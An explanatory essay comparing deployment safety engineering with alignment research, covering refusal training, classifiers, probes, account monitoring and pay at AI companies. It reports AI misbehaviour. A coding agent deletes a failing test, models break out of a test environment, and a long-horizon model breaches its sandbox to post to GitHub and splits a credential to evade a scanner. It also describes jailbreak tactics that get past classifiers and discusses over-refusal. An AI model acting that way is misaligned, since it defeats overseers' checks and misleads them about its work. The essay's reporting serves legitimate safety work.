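# Deployment safety engineering as a career, compared with alignment research

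## What deployment safety engineering is, and how it differs from alignment research

Deployment safety engineering is the applied work of keeping a released AI model's behaviour and use within set limits. Deployment safety engineers train models to refuse dangerous requests, build filters around them, watch for abuse and act against users who break the rules. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. Alignment researchers design training methods, test whether those methods work reliably, and look for signs that a model has learned goals nobody intended. Both fields are called AI safety and draw on machine learning, and large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people in both.

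The two careers developed around different kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, a model that can run commands by itself, to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. Nobody meant any harm, but training led the model to pursue the wrong thing.

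Developers can act against either harm at several points. A language model first learns from an enormous body of general text. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further, for instance on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, to shape how it behaves with users. This is the main stage at which a model learns refusal, which means declining a request that the developer's rules forbid. Refusal is unreliable because a fraudster can reword a request until the model complies, so developers also use classifiers, which are models that label text or behaviour, for example by whether it breaks a usage policy. The software around a classifier can then block an answer or alert a person. Refusal training and classifiers are both safeguards, meaning measures inside or around a model that prevent or limit harm from it.

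### How OpenAI came to have a Safety Systems team

OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation is the clearest example of deployment safety as a job in its own right. Lilian Weng, who built it, began at OpenAI in robotics. By December 2022, when OpenAI profiled her in *The power of continuous learning* (2022), she was working on Applied AI Research. After OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March, she took on the task of gathering the company's applied safety work under one team.

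The team grew to more than 80 people. Its remit has been wide from early on. OpenAI's job advert *Program Manager, Safety* lists evaluations, safeguards, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and decisions about deployment. An engineer's work is more practical. In its *Software Engineer, AI Safety* advert, OpenAI asks for someone to build and maintain anti-abuse and content moderation infrastructure, respond to live incidents on the platform, and fix their causes. It calls this work "now-term" AI safety.

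OpenAI promoted Weng to vice president of research and safety in August 2024, and she left that November. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded her as head of Safety Systems, according to The Next Web. Weng then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026 she stepped down, citing her health, and within days OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). The founder of OpenAI's deployment safety team thus came to it from applied machine learning and has now moved into developing more capable AI, though one person's career is weak evidence about a profession.

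### OpenAI's three teams of 2023

By the end of 2023, Safety Systems was one of three OpenAI teams working on AI risk. The company's attempts to explain what each team did are still a useful guide to the field.

Superalignment was the team furthest from the product. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date, and gave it four years to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so it depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI expected the technique to fail for systems much smarter than their raters. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and to test its method partly by deliberately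 training misaligned models and checking that its techniques detected them. OpenAI described this work as additional to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse.

OpenAI created its Preparedness team a few months later. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it assigned the team to assess frontier models, from those it would build in the near future to those at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team followed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covered catastrophic risk, defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Preparedness would score each model from "low" to "critical" in every category,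 before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. When a score called for new safeguards, Preparedness would collect proposals from other teams, including Safety Systems and Superalignment.

OpenAI described the division of work among Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness in two ways. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk he gave as head of the new Preparedness team, Madry (2023) divided them by who causes the harm. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment with bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness with what remained, bad people doing bad things with AI. The descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness sound nearly identical, but Preparedness had a different task, which was to measure and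 forecast the danger and work out procedures for it. The company's diagram, reproduced in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, divided the teams by model instead. It showed Safety Systems working on current models, Superalignment on superintelligence, and Preparedness as the third team.

These two schemes classify some important cases differently. A current model that deceives its users belongs to Superalignment under Madry's scheme, because the harm comes from the AI itself, but to Safety Systems under the diagram, because the model is already on sale. The model autonomy category is also awkward. Preparedness handled it, although it included a model able to copy itself out of OpenAI's control, which is hardly a case of people using AI to do harm.

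This structure ended in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also dissolved Preparedness, but OpenAI denies this.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in early 2025, when it recruited for two teams in a single advert, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*. Gemini Safety worked on the company's products. Its openings covered post-training for the core Gemini model, automated red teaming, safety for image and video generation (including classifiers outside the model), and resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The AGI Safety and Alignment team was hiring for more speculative problems, such as how to supervise systems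 that may outperform humans and how to estimate the risk from a system assumed to be misaligned.

Even there, the two teams' work overlapped. The alignment team's list included an applied interpretability post, whose holder would apply research on models' internal workings to Gemini's post-training. Google DeepMind asked applicants to both teams for research that would affect production systems on a timescale ranging from "immediately" to "a few years".

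Farquhar and Shah (2026), who lead the alignment team, say in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team aims to reduce existential risks from AI, and that it looks at more severe harms from more advanced systems than the rest of Google DeepMind does. The team tends to choose projects based on arguments about future capabilities, because Farquhar and Shah expect that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to the dangerous ones. They acknowledge that this focus has probably made the team late to useful work on present models. They usually have in mind systems with roughly human "raw intelligence" that speed up progress through other advantages, such as working faster, rather than superintelligence.

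Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also separates the two, with a Safeguards team for misuse and other teams for alignment research. Farquhar and Shah believe that safety teams at AI companies rarely do the future-oriented work they describe. This is their impression, given in a recruitment post for a competitor, but if they are right, an alignment job at OpenAI or Anthropic may involve more work on current products than applicants would expect from the title.

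### Four tests, and the jobs that strain them

In easy cases, the two careers differ in the model they serve, the source of the threat, the timing of the harm, and what the work produces. The engineer who maintains OpenAI's moderation infrastructure works on models already on sale, guards against harm that users are causing now, and produces a running system. The researcher who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023 worked on models that nobody had built yet, studied harm that the models themselves might cause later, and produced findings.

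Three other OpenAI jobs are harder to classify as deployment safety engineering or alignment research. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is in Safety Systems, but the team's mandate is to understand the misalignment risks of future AGI long before any harm occurs. Its staff build worst-case demonstrations of AI going wrong, turn them into repeatable tests for things like deception and power-seeking, and study why safeguards fail. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* is in Alignment, on a team that studies how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems. That team also builds oversight tools already in use, such as a monitor for the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Researcher, Safety Oversight* is a research job in Safety Systems, developing monitor models that detect both misuse and misalignment.

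| Post | Model served | Threat | Harm expected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineer, AI Safety | Current | User | Now | Running system |
| Misalignment Research | Mostly future | Model | Later | Mostly findings |
| Alignment Oversight | Both | Model | Both | Both |
| Safety Oversight | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Superalignment (2023) | Future | Model | Later | Findings |

The question about timing has become the most outdated, because misalignment is now doing harm. In 2023 it was natural to treat misuse as a current problem and misalignment as a future one. In 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page now lists a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports, and an account of unauthorised model activity that affected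 Australian government websites. The Hugging Face case also complicates the question about which model the work serves, because the models involved were under evaluation, neither on sale nor hypothetical.

The answer to that question depends on a forecast of whether safety work on current models will carry over to later ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI treats the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If so, an engineer hardening this year's model is also helping to make its successors safe, but the same work would have little benefit beyond this year's model if Farquhar and Shah are right that much of this kind of work will not carry over.

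A better test is whether the threat is a user or the model. It groups Misalignment Research with alignment, wherever it sits in the organisation chart, and fails outright only for Safety Oversight. But it sorts work by subject, not by the kind of work involved. A monitor that stops a coding agent from exceeding its permissions is a defence against the model, yet keeping that monitor running on live traffic is much the same job as running a fraud filter.

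The distinction between building a running system and producing a finding still holds if it is applied to a person's tasks rather than to a whole team. OpenAI wants its safety engineer to know when a quick, good-enough fix will do, and that engineer has succeeded when the system keeps working, even if nobody has learned anything general from it. On Alignment Oversight, OpenAI looks for intuition about which experiments are likely to teach the team something, and a researcher can succeed with a result that never ships.

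Many people will do both kinds of work. Alignment Oversight combines research projects of three to six months with shorter deployment sprints, so one researcher may switch between the two several times a year. This overlap is probably growing. Farquhar and Shah expect a rising share of their team's effort to go into putting its research into practice. OpenAI publishes its safety and alignment work in one list, including an entry on classifiers that read a model's internal activity and serve both purposes. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, describes such research as the shared work of many teams. Some tasks still clearly belong to only one field, since an engineer on call for a moderation outage is not doing alignment research, and a researcher who trains a deceptive model to test a detector is not yet protecting users.

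## How engineers make a deployed model safe

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write a letter from a bank telling customers to confirm their passwords on a website. A security trainer at a bank might ask for almost the same letter to show staff what to watch for. Engineers want to stop the fraudster without refusing the trainer, and no single safeguard does that reliably. OpenAI therefore layers several safeguards, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The table follows the fraudster's request through the stages.

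| Stage | Receives | Produces | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Known and expected harms | Definitions of allowed and forbidden content | Unclear borderline cases |
| Labelling | The policy and sample messages | Labelled examples | Wrong labels, too few rare cases |
| Training | Examples, and scores for sample answers | A model that declines or limits its answer | Refusing the trainer, or helping a fraudster who rewords the request |
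| Input and output classifiers | The request and the answer | A score, and a block if it is high enough | Blocking harmless text, missing disguised text |
| Account monitoring | Flags from many conversations | A ranked list of suspicious accounts | Missing misuse spread over several accounts |
| Human review | The highest-ranked cases | A decision on each | Delay, inconsistent decisions |
| Enforcement | Confirmed violations | Warnings, bans, reports to authorities | Banning an innocent user, or the offender returning under a new name |
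| Return to training | Failures from every stage | New tests and training data | Fixing only the failures already seen |

### Writing the policy and finding examples

A rule such as "no fraud" is too vague for the people who label examples, because they need to know whether the trainer's letter counts. OpenAI met this problem early, when it built its moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Weng, who later led Safety Systems, co-wrote it. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment rather than fraud, but the steps are the same for any policy. The team divided three of the categories by severity, so that a call to kill members of a group ranked as more severe than an insulting stereotype. They also met regularly to review cases where annotators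 and auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions.

To check the labels, the team audited ten samples per category that annotators had labelled as undesired, and ten that the model rated as more likely undesired than not. Nearly all messages are harmless, so in a random sample, an annotator who marked everything as harmless would agree with an auditor almost every time.

The rarity of harmful prompts also made it hard to collect training data. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so labelling random prompts would yield few examples of either. The team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. Some messages were selected at random, some for their high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

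To test this, the team ran three rounds of scoring 500,000 real messages, sending about 2,000 of them to annotators and retraining the model. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning broke some rule, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats were 22 times as common, at 0.67% against 0.03%. However, a harmful message that the model confidently rates as harmless will reach an annotator only if it is picked at random.

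The classifier also learned some false associations. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the model learned to rate the phrase itself as hateful. The team responded by adding template sentences that applied the same negative words to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither mentioning a group nor using an insult would be enough by itself for a hateful rating. This reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, so performance in those languages was largely unknown.

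OpenAI still has to search for rare cases. According to its research list, one of its recent methods, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most useful for safety tests.

### Teaching the model what to answer

A model that recognises the fraudster's request still has to learn how to reply. In the early 2020s OpenAI taught this mainly through human ratings, with erratic results. Some annotators preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no use to people elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Weng's time as head of safety, also reports that the team's first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless prompt in the test set, an error called over-refusal. The data contained too few examples of bad refusals for the model to learn that refusing could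 be a mistake.

Their alternative was to break the policy into small yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "provides some of what the user asked for". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The training process then adds these estimates, each with its own weight, to an ordinary score for helpfulness:

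total(p, c) = helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + wₙφₙ(p, c)

Here p is the user's prompt, c is the model's answer (its "completion"), each φ is a number describing the answer (usually one of the grader's probabilities), and each w is a weight. For example, the weight on criticising the user might be negative, so that a lecture scores worse than a plain refusal.

To fit the weights, the team generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed ones and an answer containing the forbidden material. For every pair of answers where one ranked above the other, the fitting procedure calculated a penalty:

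max(0, 1 + total(p, worse) − total(p, better))

The penalty is zero only when the better answer outscores the worse one by at least 1. Suppose the fake bank letter scores 3 and a polite refusal scores 1. The penalty is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If adjusting the weights changes the letter's score to 2 and the refusal's to 4, the penalty falls to zero. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimise the average penalty over all pairs. It takes a few minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response. People had to label only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

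The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with avoiding over-refusal, against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety ratings. In the human evaluation, the rule-trained model refused only 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on human ratings. But 2.7% of the rule-trained model's answers were unsafe, while the other model gave no unsafe answers. Whether the new method was better therefore depends on how much harm an unsafe answer could do. The trade-off is clearly worthwhile for rude jokes, but it might not be for weapons.

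With either method, the model still chooses between helping and refusing in most cases. This works badly for dual-use requests, like the one for the bank letter, where the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, then refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, which is easy to fake.

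For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the policy as well as the training. The main test became whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model now gives a broad overview when asked how car thieves operate, but still refuses a user who announces a plan to hurt someone. The trainer and the fraudster might both get a list of the warning signs in fake bank letters, but neither would get a finished letter.

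The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s):

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Mu and colleagues used a sum, in which enough helpfulness could in principle outweigh a penalty, so they had to choose weights that prevented this. The helpfulness score also counts safe alternatives and clear explanations, so a refusal that includes them scores higher than one that only apologises.

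Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and raised helpfulness on openly malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated these two models about equally safe (0.90 against 0.87) and more often found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful. GPT-5 beat o3 by 9 percentage points on safety for dual-use requests. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method.

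Other researchers have kept refusals but tried to make them more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Classifiers on the input and output

Training doesn't stop every jailbreak, so developers also put classifiers around the model. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of doing this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single jailbreak could do far more harm than one that produces a fake letter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then generated requests and answers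 of each kind, and the team expanded this set by translating and rephrasing the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques. When the threat changes, engineers can revise the list and generate new training data.

Two classifiers were trained on this data. The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, up from 14% without them. But it also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing.

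People competing for rewards of up to $15,000 spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. The team traced one apparent success to a software error that let the system keep sending users up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Errors like this in the code around the classifier are one reason the job needs software engineers as well as machine learning researchers.

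### Rare misuse and the value of a second check

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 10 million messages break the policy, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful messages (its recall) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 950 harmful messages and 49,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

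A second check could examine only the flagged messages. If it has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, about 902 harmful messages and 500 harmless ones remain flagged, so about 64% of the flags are right. But the second check also discards some harmful messages, which raises the total missed from 50 to about 98 and lowers overall recall from 95% to about 90%.

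This calculation depends heavily on the two checks making mistakes independently. Both may wrongly flag the security trainer's letter because it looks exactly like fraud. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the classifier's false alarms instead of 1%, only about 15% of the remaining flags would be right.

Engineers can catch some of the missed cases by making the initial check more sensitive, since a flag no longer blocks anyone by itself. Anthropic's newer system works this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses in the older system. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. They first built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

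The team reduced the computation with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of it. It screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. When the team ran the system on a month of real traffic with blocking turned off, it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

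| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, over about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, and one or two more would have erased its lead over the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

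The probe also shares fewer errors with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers share with each other. This brings the system closer to the independent checks in the example, although the errors are still related. The approach has spread quickly. Google DeepMind also uses probes as an initial check that uses little compute, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, and OpenAI now trains similar monitors to interrupt violations as they happen.

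### From a flag to a banned account

Account monitoring combines evidence from a customer's separate exchanges, so it can reveal patterns that a classifier checking one exchange would miss, such as forty requests for bank letters in a week. It matters most for organised misuse, such as the 2025 campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations.

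Anthropic has recently started using Claude itself to find suspicious conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude reports the type of harm, if any, and whether it refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. The conversation is already in the model's memory, so the assessment takes little extra computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

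Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false flags in 10 million harmless conversations, far too many for people to read, so the priority score is essential. A jailbreak that misleads Claude during the conversation could also distort its assessment. Zhang and colleagues use the method as an additional layer, and say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods missed.

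Human reviewers then decide the difficult cases. By 2024 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to help make moderation decisions and develop policies. This let the company revise its rules faster and reduced its human moderators' exposure to abusive material (OpenAI, 2024). If a reviewer concludes that the forty letters are part of a fraud, the company can suspend or ban the account. OpenAI also reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and in November 2026 it announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

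### Long tasks and the return of failures to training

Agents make it harder to decide what to check. An agent working for a fraudster might collect customers' names, copy a bank's logo, draft a letter and send it, and each step could look like ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this problem that arose without a fraudster, while the company's staff were using a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model was told to post some results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment in which it ran) and published them on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces to keep the scanner from detecting it whole.

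OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

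OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by July 2026 had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of use. OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare this monitor with Anthropic's classifiers. Tests built from past incidents are also better at showing that a known problem is fixed than at finding a new one. Still, this is an unusually complete example of feeding failures back into training, and the same engineers' methods may help against misalignment as well as misuse.

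### When users can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The developer can then do little to monitor use, update safeguards or ban users, and it cannot recall the copies.

The Chinese company Moonshot therefore acted earlier, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed the material from both the training text and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material.

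That reduction is modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the new one is far better at hacking even after the cuts. General coding ability probably explains much of this, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it require similar knowledge. More precise filtering may help. In one study included in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. But in another, further training on harmless answers from guarded frontier models restored up to 71% of the harmful capability that open-weight models had lacked.

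## Skills, pay and job security in the two careers

At OpenAI, pay varies more within deployment safety than between deployment safety and alignment research. The *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* role has a base salary of $185,000 to $385,000. The engineer builds internal tools for the rest of Safety Systems, such as software for labelling data and reviewing model failures, with a focus on mental health and vulnerable users. OpenAI wants at least five years of engineering experience, fluency in web technologies such as JavaScript and React, and an interest in machine learning, but it does not require machine learning experience.

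OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* role, also in Safety Systems, pays $380,000 to $500,000, starting near the top of the engineer's range. OpenAI is looking for a senior researcher with four or more years in AI safety, a relevant degree, and experience of safety work on deployed models. The job includes adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them) and putting new methods into OpenAI's main models.

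OpenAI's pay for alignment research falls in between. Its *Researcher, Alignment Science* post pays $250,000 to $445,000 for experiments on getting models to follow users' intent and report their mistakes. The post has no minimum years of experience, but it requires strong hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. Misalignment Research, the alignment post within Safety Systems, pays $295,000 to $445,000 and requires four or more years in red teaming, security research or a related field. A PhD or master's degree is optional.

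Other companies' adverts allow only a partial comparison. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* role pays $350,000 to $500,000 and involves building classifiers, detecting coordinated attacks that span many conversations, and defending agents against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Google DeepMind's advert for *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) gives no salary. The role required a PhD or equivalent experience and a significant record in post-training language models, but experience in safety or alignment was only an advantage.

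The OpenAI and Anthropic adverts are undated, so the table shows the date of a saved copy of each. For the Google DeepMind post, which has since closed, it shows the date a job site last confirmed the listing.

| Post | Field | Experience required | Base salary | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Engineering | Deployment safety | 5+ years in engineering | $185,000–385,000 | 31 August |
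| OpenAI, Robustness & Safety Training | Deployment safety | 4+ years in AI safety | $380,000–500,000 | 5 October |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | Alignment | Hands-on work with large models | $250,000–445,000 | 9 June |
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | Alignment | 4+ years in red teaming, security or similar | $295,000–445,000 | 9 June |
| Anthropic, Safeguards | Deployment safety | 4+ years in machine learning or research | $350,000–500,000 | 31 May |
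| Google DeepMind, Gemini Safety | Deployment safety | PhD or equivalent, plus post-training | Not given | 7 May |

The fairest comparison between the careers is probably between two OpenAI posts, Robustness and Safety Training and Misalignment Research. Both are senior research posts in Safety Systems, and OpenAI asks for four years' experience in each. The deployment post, Robustness and Safety Training, pays $85,000 more at the bottom of the range and $55,000 more at the top. However, these figures come from one pair of adverts copied four months apart, and OpenAI may have raised its pay in between.

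Base salary is also only part of what these companies pay. OpenAI adds equity to all four posts, and its advert for the robustness researcher mentions performance bonuses. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, so the equity could be worth more than the salary or much less than a new employee hoped. A salary range nearly $200,000 wide, like the one for Alignment Science, must cover people at quite different levels. Anthropic says the years of experience it requires depend on the level of the job.

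Company job adverts make alignment research look better paid than it is, because many alignment researchers don't work at companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, also describes posts in universities and nonprofits in its guide *AI safety technical research*. It says that nonprofits pay competitive wages but guesses that universities pay less. Universities have few equivalent jobs in deployment safety, because they seldom have a widely used model to protect.

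### Moving from deployment safety to alignment research

Among deployment safety staff, researchers have the easiest route into alignment research. Someone who has spent four years on adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback already has most of what OpenAI wants for Alignment Science, where the main tools are reinforcement learning and evaluation. The goal changes from making models resist attackers to making them follow intent, but the daily work of training a model, measuring the results and trying again is much the same.

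Machine-learning engineers are nearly as well placed to move into alignment research. Anthropic's Safeguards engineers build classifiers and research automated red teaming, and Anthropic lists interpretability and reinforcement learning as useful experience. OpenAI's Misalignment Research team may suit them better than Alignment Science, because OpenAI explicitly recruits from red teaming and adversarial machine learning. An engineer who has spent years finding ways around a filter can use the same habits to find out when a model deceives its overseers.

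80,000 Hours says that a strong software engineer could apply immediately to help carry out alignment experiments, even without a background in machine learning. But five years of building web tools would not satisfy OpenAI's request for hands-on work with large models. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, Google DeepMind wanted research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and a hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library within a few weeks. Parts of the guide date from 2023 or earlier, and coding agents have probably made both tests much easier to pass, so passing one would now be weaker evidence of an applicant's skill.

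Policy specialists, who write the rules that a model should follow, have the least direct route into alignment research, though Andrea Vallone has made the move. She founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and led its work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. She joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. But she was a senior researcher who had contributed to GPT-4 and GPT-5, so her move is weak evidence that someone who has only written policy could do the same.

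A deployment background helps people join alignment research more than it helps them lead it. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and they need a stronger grasp of theory and better judgement about which experiments are worth running. A deployment background is of little use for theoretical alignment research, where people spend much of their time proving theorems.

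### The shortage of people who can implement

Rohin Shah's account of hiring at Google DeepMind suggests that deployment experience is more valuable to alignment teams than their job titles imply. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that the AGI safety and alignment team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but that the hard part was putting the ideas into Gemini.

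Shah said the difficulty is that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that one model must follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and handle many languages, among perhaps a hundred requirements. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. So the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and somebody has to check that each one has done no damage elsewhere.

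Shah said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who want to do "the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He still wanted research taste and conceptual ability, partly because an implementer has to build good evaluations and avoid tuning the system just to pass them.

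This is encouraging for someone trained in deployment work. An engineer who has reduced a classifier's false alarms without slowing the product down has done, on a smaller scale, what Shah's team finds difficult. The Alignment Science advert is also encouraging, since OpenAI expects its researchers to integrate successful techniques into training and deployment.

Shah, however, was describing only one team at one company, which was hiring less at the time than OpenAI or Anthropic. An engineer who builds labelling tools may also never have worked on the training process, where most of the conflicting requirements arise. The best preparation for this kind of alignment job is therefore deployment work that changes the model or the system serving it, and a software engineer in Safety Systems might benefit from looking for such projects early.

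### Which skills agents are replacing

Shah spoke before the latest improvements in coding agents, which could ease a shortage of implementers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

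| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

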